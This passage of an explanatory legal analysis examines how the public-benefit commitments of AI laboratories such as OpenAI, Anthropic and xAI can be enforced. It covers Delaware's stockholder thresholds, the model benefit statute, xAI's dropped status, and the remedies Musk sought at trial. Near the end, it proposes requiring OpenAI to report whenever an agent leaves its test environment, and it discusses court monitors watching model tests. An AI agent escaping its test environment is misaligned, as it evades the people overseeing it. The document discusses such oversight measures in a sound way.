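The board therefore chooses the standard for the company's performance and judges whether the company has met it. An AI laboratory could adopt the objective of giving people wide access to AI, count its free users, and report that the number had doubled. The laboratory would also have to report on the interests of people its products might harm, but the board would choose that measure too.

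A PBC doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require this. OpenAI's memorandum with California requires the company to publish a report, but not to have an outsider check it.

Under section 365(b), the directors owe the public no duty to pursue the benefit. If the board of a PBC that exists to improve rural health care closed every rural clinic and opened new ones in rich suburbs, the patients could not sue the directors for abandoning the purpose. A patient injured at one of the clinics could sue the company, just as she could sue an ordinary business.

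### The 2 percent rule at OpenAI Group

Section 367 allows a suit to enforce the balancing requirement only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. An ordinary Delaware corporation has no such minimum for derivative suits, as a casebook on the open textbook platform H2O points out, so a person with one share can bring one.

In the 2017 edition of the Delaware Code, section 367 was headed "Derivative suits". The legislature rewrote it in 2020 to cover "any other type of action" to enforce the balancing requirement, so a small stockholder cannot avoid the ownership minimum by suing in her own name instead of the company's.

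At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2 percent of the company was worth about $17 billion. OpenAI started a new funding round in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The round reached $15 billion, half of what OpenAI had first sought, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. At the round's reported $1.25 trillion valuation, 2 percent is worth $25 billion.

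At least five holders probably have that much.

| Holder | Size of holding | Other ties to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025, less after later rounds | Appoints the directors |
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025, less after later rounds | Business partner |
| SoftBank | Has invested about $65 billion | Investor |
| Nvidia | Has invested about $30 billion | Chip supplier |
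| Greg Brockman | About $30 billion of stock in May 2026 | OpenAI's president |

SoftBank's $65 billion would be 5.2 percent of a company worth $1.25 trillion, and Nvidia's $30 billion would be 2.4 percent. Both should exceed the minimum if they have kept their shares and paid no more than the November price for them. Brockman's stock was about 3.5 percent of the company at the March valuation.

These holders have little reason to sue on the public's behalf. Brockman would be challenging decisions he probably helped make. Nvidia sells more chips if OpenAI grows faster. Microsoft might well object to a decision that hurt its investment. Microsoft or another large investor could use section 367 to argue that the board had given the public too much weight, because the section also requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests.

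The Foundation has the best reason to enforce the mission, but it can replace the company's directors more quickly than it can sue them. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing themselves. The attorneys general could still enforce the mission indirectly through the Foundation's stock. If the Foundation ignored a clear failure to pursue the mission, Jennings or Bonta could claim that its directors had breached their duty to the charity by not using its rights as a stockholder.

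Employees are more likely to care if a company neglects its mission, as the former OpenAI staff who signed Not For Private Gain's letter did. But a former safety researcher with $10 million of stock would need 2,499 others with as much stock to join them before the group could sue.

A small stockholder might still be able to sue, because section 367 covers only suits to enforce the balancing requirement. She could sue over a director's self-dealing, for example. She could also argue that the section does not cover the rule in OpenAI Group's charter that directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, because that rule replaces balancing. OpenAI would answer that she was in effect suing to enforce the public benefit. Her argument fits the section's wording better, but a court might hesitate to let someone with one share bring a suit that the legislature reserved for holders of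 at least 2 percent.

### What a stock market listing would change

For a company listed on a national stock exchange, section 367 sets the minimum holding needed to sue at 2 percent of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The $2 million figure is lower for any company worth more than $100 million. If OpenAI listed its shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the minimum would fall from $25 billion to $2 million. The former researcher could then sue alone, and 100 people with $20,000 each could sue together.

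OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when it was still valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The company said then that a listing might "be a while". In September Altman ruled one out for 2026, citing concerns about AI safety, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's potential mega IPO joins ranks of world's biggest listings*. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) described the plans as "temporarily on ice". In November Brockman said the company would be ready in 2027, but he did not commit it to a date.

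Anthropic, also a PBC, has already listed. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after it sold them at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, about 24,100 shares are worth $2 million, which is less than a five-hundred-thousandth of the company but enough to sue under section 367. This right may matter more at Anthropic because public stockholders cannot outvote the founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the vote, or the trust that elects four of the seven directors.

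An investor who buys enough shares must still meet the ordinary conditions for derivative suits, which section 367 leaves in place. Section 327 requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the events took place, so a safety group that bought $2 million of stock after a dangerous release could sue over later releases but not that one. The group would usually also have to ask the board to bring the case, or show why the directors could not fairly consider the request.

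A low minimum also lets people sue for reasons unrelated to the mission. A competitor could buy $2 million of OpenAI's stock on the first day of trading and wait for a decision it could challenge. Courts defer to directors' informed and disinterested decisions, which should defeat many weak cases, but OpenAI would still have to pay lawyers and answer the complaints. The legislature could have reduced this risk by setting a higher minimum for very large companies.

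### What the courts have decided

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but stockholders still can't easily predict from case law how a suit over a neglected public benefit would end. The July 2026 ruling on MPower Financing offers little guidance because the stockholders sued for a better price, not to enforce the public benefit.

The court therefore did not have to decide whether a stockholder can win by showing that the directors never seriously considered the public benefit. Such a suit would need plaintiffs who own enough stock to qualify, care more about the benefit than about profit, and have failed to persuade the board in private. Few investors in an unlisted company are likely to meet all three conditions, partly because a fund that owns 5 percent of a company can usually raise concerns directly with the chief executive.

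### The model statute's enforcement proceeding

Unlike Delaware, most states with benefit corporations have laws that draw on a model statute promoted by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social and environmental performance. The model requires a company to pursue a general benefit to society and the environment, and complaints that it has not done so are brought in a special suit called a "benefit enforcement proceeding".

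| | Delaware PBC | Model benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One or more specific benefits that the company chooses | General benefit to society and the environment, plus any specific ones |
| Who can sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million of stock if the company is listed | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class of shares, holders of 5% of a parent company, and anyone the articles name |
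| Reporting | To stockholders, every two years | To the public, every year, using an outside organization's standard |

The model legislation improves on Delaware law by letting a single director sue. If one of nine directors thinks the board is ignoring the company's purpose, she can go to court even if she owns no stock. In Delaware she would need to find stockholders with enough shares, and those who appointed her might replace her in the meantime.

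The model legislation also lets a company name others who may sue, so an AI laboratory could name a university, a safety organization or the attorney general. Section 367 seems to prevent a Delaware PBC from doing this in its certificate, since it bars any suit over the board's balancing duty unless the plaintiffs own enough stock. A Delaware company could still sign a contract that lets an outsider enforce particular promises.

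The model legislation is weak in other ways. It does not let a court award damages against the company for failing to create a public benefit, so a plaintiff pays for a suit that cannot win money. Companies can give outsiders the right to sue, but few are likely to do so, and the state has no right to sue unless the company grants it. People who live near a polluting factory or use a dangerous product have no more power to enforce the company's purpose under the model legislation than they do in Delaware.

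### Attorneys general and PBCs that no charity controls

Delaware's PBC statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the public benefit. Section 367 would bar her from suing over how directors balance that benefit against stockholders' interests, because it requires plaintiffs to own a minimum amount of stock and the state would not meet that requirement. She can act for a charity's beneficiaries, but a PBC's directors owe no duty to the people who benefit from its purpose, so there is no duty for her to enforce on their behalf.

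Delaware's attorney general still has some general powers over every Delaware corporation. She can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its corporate powers. Revocation could punish a company that was a fraud from the start, but it would be far out of proportion for a laboratory that tested a model too little. Closing a company that millions of people use would also harm many of the people she was trying to protect.

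Consumer protection law is more practical. If a laboratory advertised that its public benefit came first while its directors ignored it, a state could argue that the advertising was deceptive. Bonta makes a similar argument in his suit about OpenAI's promises on testing. But this argument depends on a public promise, so a company that made none could neglect its public benefit without deceiving anyone.

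A state could also sue as a shareholder, through a public pension fund. These funds own shares in most large listed companies, and $2 million is a tiny holding for such a fund. A state fund that had held Anthropic's stock since before a disputed decision could meet the requirements of section 367 without help from private investors. Its trustees would have to justify the suit as good for the retired teachers and police officers who depend on the fund's returns, so they would probably sue only where neglecting the mission also threatened the company's value.

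OpenAI is different because the Foundation, which the attorneys general supervise, would own far more than 2 percent of the company even if it gave up its Class N shares. Attorneys general have no similar influence over a PBC owned by private investors.

### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Musk's AI company was once a benefit corporation too. X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business registry. Peterson revealed its benefit status in The Information, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. The Decoder reported that its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment" and that Nevada law required a yearly assessment and a public report. Only a director or a large shareholder could bring a claim over the purpose, according to Gizmodo.

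xAI ended this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relied on a CNBC report about the state's records. Musk was then suing OpenAI in a California state court for abandoning its mission. He dropped that case in June and filed the federal one in August.

The change went largely unnoticed for 15 months, until CNBC reported it in August 2025. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had become public benefit corporations, and xAI's lawyers reportedly described it that way in court that month. xAI did not answer questions about why it had dropped the status. It may have wanted to avoid the yearly reports or to make itself simpler for investors.

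Musk's critics can fairly point out that his own conduct contrasts with his case against OpenAI. *Musk testifies for a second day* (Delouya and Gold, 2026) reports from the trial that in 2017 he told the head of his family office to register a PBC in OpenAI's name "in case it was needed". When asked at the trial whether operating as a for-profit was a safety risk for an AI company, Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI faces that risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He also acknowledged that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models, Piedmont Exedra reported.

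Musk's legal position was still consistent. "There's nothing wrong with having a for-profit organization," he testified, according to Malay Mail's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026), and he objected only to turning a charity into one. Investors in xAI bought shares and kept them after the company changed its status. Donors to OpenAI received only a promise about how it would use their money. A charity's assets remain permanently tied to its purpose, whereas a benefit corporation's owners can vote to abandon its purpose.

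xAI later combined with Musk's social network, X, without becoming a benefit corporation again. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired it in early 2026 and listed on Nasdaq that June. Anyone can now buy a small share of xAI's business by buying SpaceX stock, but a stockholder with $2 million of it cannot enforce a benefit purpose that xAI gave up two years earlier.

After xAI dropped its benefit status, it powered a data center in Tennessee with gas turbines that residents blamed for air pollution. Keeping the status would not have let those residents sue over xAI's stated concern for the environment. They would have needed help from a sympathetic director or large stockholder, or a different law to sue under, such as one on air quality.

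### The vote to leave

The model statute requires two-thirds of the votes in each class of shares to end benefit status, and Nevada's law follows the model closely. This requirement is a meaningful barrier in a company with many independent owners, but a weak one where the founder and a few allies hold most of the stock, as was probably the case at xAI in 2024.

Delaware also once required the approval of two-thirds of a company's shares to drop its public benefit. The rule was in section 363, which the Delaware General Assembly wrote when it created the public benefit corporation (PBC) to set the votes needed to become a PBC or stop being one. The legislature removed these requirements in 2020, and section 363 of that year's Delaware Code covers only nonprofits. It still bars a nonprofit from merging with a PBC, so the OpenAI Foundation could not simply merge into OpenAI Group.

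Giving up PBC status now takes an ordinary charter amendment, which needs the board's approval and usually a majority of the outstanding voting shares. In a company with 90 million voting shares, blocking the change now takes 45 million shares, up from just over 30 million before the 2020 change. The 2020 change also made it easier for ordinary companies to become PBCs. That was a reasonable aim, since a company may never become a PBC if it cannot easily stop being one. But the legislature could have lowered the vote required to become a PBC without lowering the vote required to leave.

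xAI quietly gave up its benefit corporation status. OpenAI Group could not do the same while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, because the October 2025 conditions require the company to get the Foundation's approval and notify California before changing its mission.

### Is permission enough?

Defenders of the PBC say it was designed to free directors who want to serve the public, not to let outsiders sue, so critics are judging it by the wrong test. An ordinary company's directors may worry that stockholders will sue if they turn down a profitable but harmful contract. A PBC's directors can refuse it and explain that they weighed the harm. Letting the public sue could undo this freedom, because anyone who disagreed with how the directors balanced the interests could sue them.

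On this view, investors and reputation provide the rest of the enforcement. A laboratory that calls itself a PBC attracts employees, customers and investors who care about its purpose and can leave if the laboratory stops pursuing it. In May 2025, Altman told reporters that raising money might be easier if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", but that its mission ruled this out. His remark suggests that the PBC form makes raising money somewhat harder, and a company that accepts this may be serious about its purpose.

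Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, so investors are clearly willing to buy stock in a public benefit corporation whose directors may put other interests ahead of theirs. But they may not object if the directors stop putting those interests first, since most of them presumably bought the shares because they expected the price to rise.

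xAI is the critics' best example. Reputation can discipline a company only if people know what it is doing, and for more than a year most people did not know that xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation. Its investors had no obvious complaint. People who cared about the environment had the strongest reason to object, but they had no vote and no right to sue.

Critics also argue that permission to pursue a public benefit helps only if the directors already want to use it. A board that never mentions the benefit except in its report every two years faces almost no legal risk, especially if the company is not listed. Defenders reply that stockholders can replace such a board, but this depends on stockholders being willing to accept less profit than the board is earning them.

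A laboratory that wanted to bind its future directors could make its benefit corporation rules stricter without new legislation. Section 366 lets its certificate require a yearly public statement and certification by an outside body. The certificate could also restore the two-thirds vote needed to give up benefit corporation status, or require a larger one. If the laboratory adopted these terms before it took money from investors, later owners would find it much harder to give up that status as xAI did, and they could not do it in secret.

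## What a court could order

The right to sue over an AI lab's mission is worth little unless a court can order a useful remedy. Musk asked for several of the strongest orders available, but his claims failed, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers never had to decide whether to grant any of them.

### The orders and their tests

Judges have wide discretion once they find that a charity's leaders have breached its purpose. California's section 5142 lets a plaintiff sue to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" the breach, as Musk (2026) stressed in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*. The table simplifies the usual tests.

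| Order | What the court usually needs to find | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Harm that money cannot repair, and more benefit than harm from the order | Conduct |
| Removal of a director | Dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or a breach of duty | Who is in charge |
| Repayment of gains | A profit that came from the wrong | Money |
| Constructive trust | Identifiable property that the holder got wrongfully and that should belong to the charity | Who owns that property |
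| Monitor | Good reason to doubt that the defendants will obey without supervision | What the court knows |
| Redirection to a similar charity | A purpose that has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful | Which charity holds the assets |
| Dissolution | Abuse too serious for a milder order to cure | Whether the charity exists |
| Reversal of a transaction | That the parties can return roughly to where they were, without hurting people who paid in good faith | Ownership and control |

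A court can impose a constructive trust even if no one intended to create one. It treats the property as if its holder had been keeping it for the charity all along. Suppose a food bank's treasurer steals $10,000 and uses it to buy shares that are now worth $80,000. If he only had to repay the theft, he would keep $70,000, but under a constructive trust the food bank gets the shares.

Redirection is a remedy for failed purposes rather than bad management. If a disease disappears, a court can let a charity that was fighting it work on a related disease. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose, ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, has not failed in this way, so a court that found its directors disloyal would have more reason to replace them than to give the foundation's stock to other charities.

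If a court dissolved the OpenAI Foundation, its remaining assets would go to another charity or to government, as OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires. But another charity would not automatically take over the Foundation's powers over OpenAI Group's board and releases. Judges are also reluctant to dissolve charities, as the judge in the NRA case was.

### What Musk asked for

In January 2026 Musk asked for OpenAI's gains to go to him. On April 7, less than three weeks before the trial, he gave up any money for himself and asked for five orders:

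- a permanent injunction holding the nonprofit and the company to safety-first development and open research;
- Altman's removal from the nonprofit's board, and his and Greg Brockman's removal as officers of the company;
- the return to the charity of the stock and other benefits the two men had received;
- the return to the charity of other gains from the for-profit business, including Microsoft's;
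- the reversal of the for-profit conversion.

OpenAI (2026) objected that this was a new case. At a hearing in March, Musk's lawyer had told the judge that he wanted the same remedy on all four claims then remaining. OpenAI also argued that a suit to recover money for the nonprofit was a derivative suit, which the judge had already ruled Musk could not bring.

That argument is stronger against the unjust enrichment claim than against the claim for breach of charitable trust. A plaintiff enforcing a charitable trust ordinarily asks for the property to go back to the charity, and section 5142 expressly allows suits to "correct" a breach.

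Musk asked the court to remove Altman as a director, but section 5223 of the Corporations Code lets a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general make that request, and Musk was none of these. He cited two California cases in which charity directors had lost their positions, but OpenAI pointed out that the attorney general had brought both. Removing Altman and Greg Brockman as company officers would have needed a separate order, although the Foundation could remove them without a court by appointing company directors willing to dismiss them.

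### How the damages reached $134 billion

Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, is an economist and venture capitalist. According to OpenAI's filing, he multiplied the for-profit company's current value by the nonprofit's share, then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. He put that fraction at 50 to 75 percent.

This produced a range of $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026), Wazzan added between $13.3 billion and $25.06 billion for Microsoft's gains, bringing the total to between about $79 billion and $134 billion. Dividing the two ends of the first range by his percentages suggests that he valued the nonprofit's stake at between $131 billion and $146 billion. The lower value is close to what the stake was worth at the recapitalization.

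The percentage matters most. Even the low figure for OpenAI is more than 1,700 times what Musk gave. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists Wazzan's four reasons for crediting so much to Musk:

- his share of OpenAI's funding before he left in 2018;
- the stake that a 2017 draft would have given him in a for-profit OpenAI;
- his stake in xAI;
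- his contributions other than money.

OpenAI and Microsoft argued in *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) that nobody could check the calculation, because Wazzan never said how much weight he gave each reason. Asked how much of the range came from donations, he replied that "all of it is attributed to all of it." He looked at Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, in xAI. Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports another objection, that donors to a nonprofit don't own any of it.

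These criticisms are persuasive. The 2017 draft shows what the founders considered for a company they never formed, and Musk's stake in xAI is weak evidence of what his gifts did for OpenAI. Musk's side could fairly reply that early money and a famous name can decide whether a new laboratory survives, and that no standard formula measures that effect.

Gonzalez Rogers shared some of the doubts. "Do I find it convincing? Not really," she said at the March 13 hearing, according to Capacity (2026). She still let Wazzan testify because she thought the flaws affected how much weight his opinion deserved, not whether jurors could hear it. PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge* reports that she also said "this trial is done" without him, since Musk had no other evidence of damages. She seemed unlikely to allow punitive damages, Local News Matters reported, and she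 ruled that Musk could not recover the same gain twice.

News reports gave higher totals during the trial. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported a figure of up to $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) cited CNBC for a figure of $180 billion. Neither article explains the calculation. OpenAI's rising valuation may be one reason for the increase. If the Foundation owned 22 percent of a company worth $852 billion, Wazzan's top percentage would give $141 billion, and adding his January figure for Microsoft would bring the total to $166 billion.

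All these totals overstate what the charity could have gained. Wazzan testified that the whole OpenAI portion was a gain by the nonprofit, so when Musk redirected the money to the nonprofit, it would have been paying itself. Only Microsoft's portion, $13.3 billion to $25.06 billion, would have been new money.

Altman's and Brockman's gains would have been new money too, but Wazzan had not estimated them. Musk's lawyer pressed Brockman about his stake of almost $30 billion and quoted his 2017 journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). Under the test in the pretrial order, a wrongdoer repays the net profit attributable to the wrong. If Brockman should never have held any stock, that profit could be his whole stake. If the breach was narrower, such as an unfair price for the charity's assets, a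 court would have to separate the profit due to the breach from what he earned by helping to build the company.

In his original complaint, Musk also sought a constructive trust over assets traceable to his gifts, according to HackerNoon's *Musk Wants It All* (2024). Tracing them would have been hard, because an accountant who testified for OpenAI concluded that it had spent all of the donations on its mission. Brockman's shares would have been an easier target, because a court can identify them and decide who should own them.

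### Why a completed restructuring is hard to reverse

Musk called reversing the conversion his most fundamental request, but he would have had to say which change to undo. Reversing only the October 2025 recapitalization would restore the capped-profit company of 2019, which he also objected to. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified that the earlier restructurings concerned him, not the 2025 transaction.

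Going back to a pure nonprofit would mean returning investors' money, much of which has presumably been spent on computers and salaries. It may also go further than the law requires. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, Local News Matters reported. Time (2026) quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as saying a reversal would have been "catastrophic" for OpenAI.

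Musk relied on antitrust cases in which courts had ordered companies to undo mergers, including one where the plaintiff sued four years after the merger closed. Those cases show that a delay in suing does not always prevent such an order. But a merged company can usually sell the shops or factory it bought. OpenAI has no separate business to hand back, and undoing its conversion would mean canceling or rewriting the rights of thousands of people.

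Section 5142 protects people who paid in good faith, and it also bars a court from canceling a contract unless everyone who signed it is a party to the lawsuit. Musk sued Microsoft but not SoftBank or the other large investors, so the second rule alone would probably have protected their shares.

Microsoft would have argued that it invested in good faith. Its witnesses testified that they had investigated before investing and found no agreement with Musk about a for-profit subsidiary. A 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans would have helped Musk respond. Later investors had certainly heard of Musk's lawsuit, but that doesn't mean they knew the restriction he claimed actually existed.

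OpenAI employees received stock as part of their pay. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, testified that his stock was worth more than $10 million. Most employees had no part in deciding how to restructure the company, and some may have sold their shares or borrowed against them.

A court could avoid canceling anyone's shares by ordering OpenAI Group to issue new ones to the Foundation, but this would reduce the value of every other stockholder's shares. If the company had 1,000 shares and the Foundation owned 220, raising its stake to 30 percent would take about 114 new shares, and a saver with $20,000 of stock would lose about $2,000. After a stock market listing, people who bought shares the week before the order, knowing nothing about the dispute, would lose the same proportion as early investors.

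For these reasons, the attorney general's longer time limit is less useful than it appears. Bonta may still be able to sue over the recapitalization in 2035, but by then a court could probably order only new shares, payments and changes in control.

### Stopping a deal before it closes

A judge who stops a transaction in advance only has to keep things as they are, because no investor has paid yet and no employee has received new stock. That is why Pennsylvania could protect Hershey with one temporary order in 2002, and why 21 days' warning of a change of control at OpenAI is useful to California.

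It is difficult to prove a case in time to stop a deal. Musk asked for a preliminary injunction in November 2024, when he had little evidence from inside OpenAI. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a "stretch", according to Fortune (2025). She refused the injunction in March, partly because he was asking for the main result of the lawsuit "with a cursory record, and without the benefit of a trial". The faster trial she offered began in April 2026, six months after the recapitalization was completed.

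Musk did not ask the judge to stop OpenAI's revised plan when the company disclosed it in September 2025. He would probably have lost, since the nonprofit was keeping control and two attorneys general had negotiated the terms. But a failed motion would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue, as it did in April 2026, that he had let investors and business partners rely on the finished transaction.

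Judges also have to consider the harm of stopping a good deal. If a court had frozen OpenAI's conversion for a year and then found nothing wrong, the company might have lost funding it could not replace. A milder order could have let the deal close but required OpenAI to warn every new investor in writing that a court might change the terms. Investors could then have priced the risk, and could not have claimed later that they were unaware of it.

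### Could a judge supervise safety?

Musk's proposed injunction would have put any future product release, fundraising or corporate transaction that affected the founding commitments under the court's "continuing jurisdiction and contempt authority". OpenAI called this "not remotely administrable", because the judge would have had to review business decisions indefinitely.

OpenAI was right about that version. A federal injunction must describe the required conduct in reasonable detail, so that people know how to obey it and a judge can tell whether they have. An order to be "safety-first" would be too vague, because two experts could disagree about whether a release met it.

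The trial would also have given the judge little basis for such an order. She let Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testify about AI's risks in general and companies' incentives to ignore them, but did not let him say that those risks could become catastrophic. He offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, and a court would need evidence of what was wrong with them before ordering changes.

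Narrower orders would be easier to supervise because compliance would be easier to check. A judge could require the Safety and Security Committee to write down its reasons for each release, or require OpenAI to tell the attorney general within three days whenever an agent leaves its test environment. California's pending request for an order that OpenAI test its models safely will need similar detail, which may need frequent revision as the models change.

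A court could appoint a monitor to do much of this work. Musk cited the J. Paul Getty Trust, an art charity in Los Angeles that had an independent monitor after its head's financial misconduct. A monitor at an AI laboratory would need engineers as well as accountants, and the right to watch tests as they happen. The monitor would report problems, and the judge would rule only when the two sides disagreed.

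Orders about money need much less supervision, but they would not make a model safer. A payment can also be worth less to the charity than its stated amount. If OpenAI Group paid the Foundation $100 billion and the Foundation owned 22 percent of the company, the Foundation's shares would lose about $22 billion in value. The company might not have that much cash, so the payment would probably have to be in stock.

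Removing Altman could affect safety only if his successor made different choices, and the same board would probably appoint that successor. A court could do more by ordering the Foundation to fill most of its board with people who do not sit on the company's board. Compliance would be easy to check, and the order would leave decisions about particular models to directors who have no duty to the company's investors.

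The parties could also agree to such terms and ask a judge to put them in a court order. OpenAI's memorandum with California is only a contract. If OpenAI breaks it, Bonta has to sue, prove the breach and then ask for an order. If the same promises were in a court order, he could skip the lawsuit and ask the judge to hold OpenAI in contempt.
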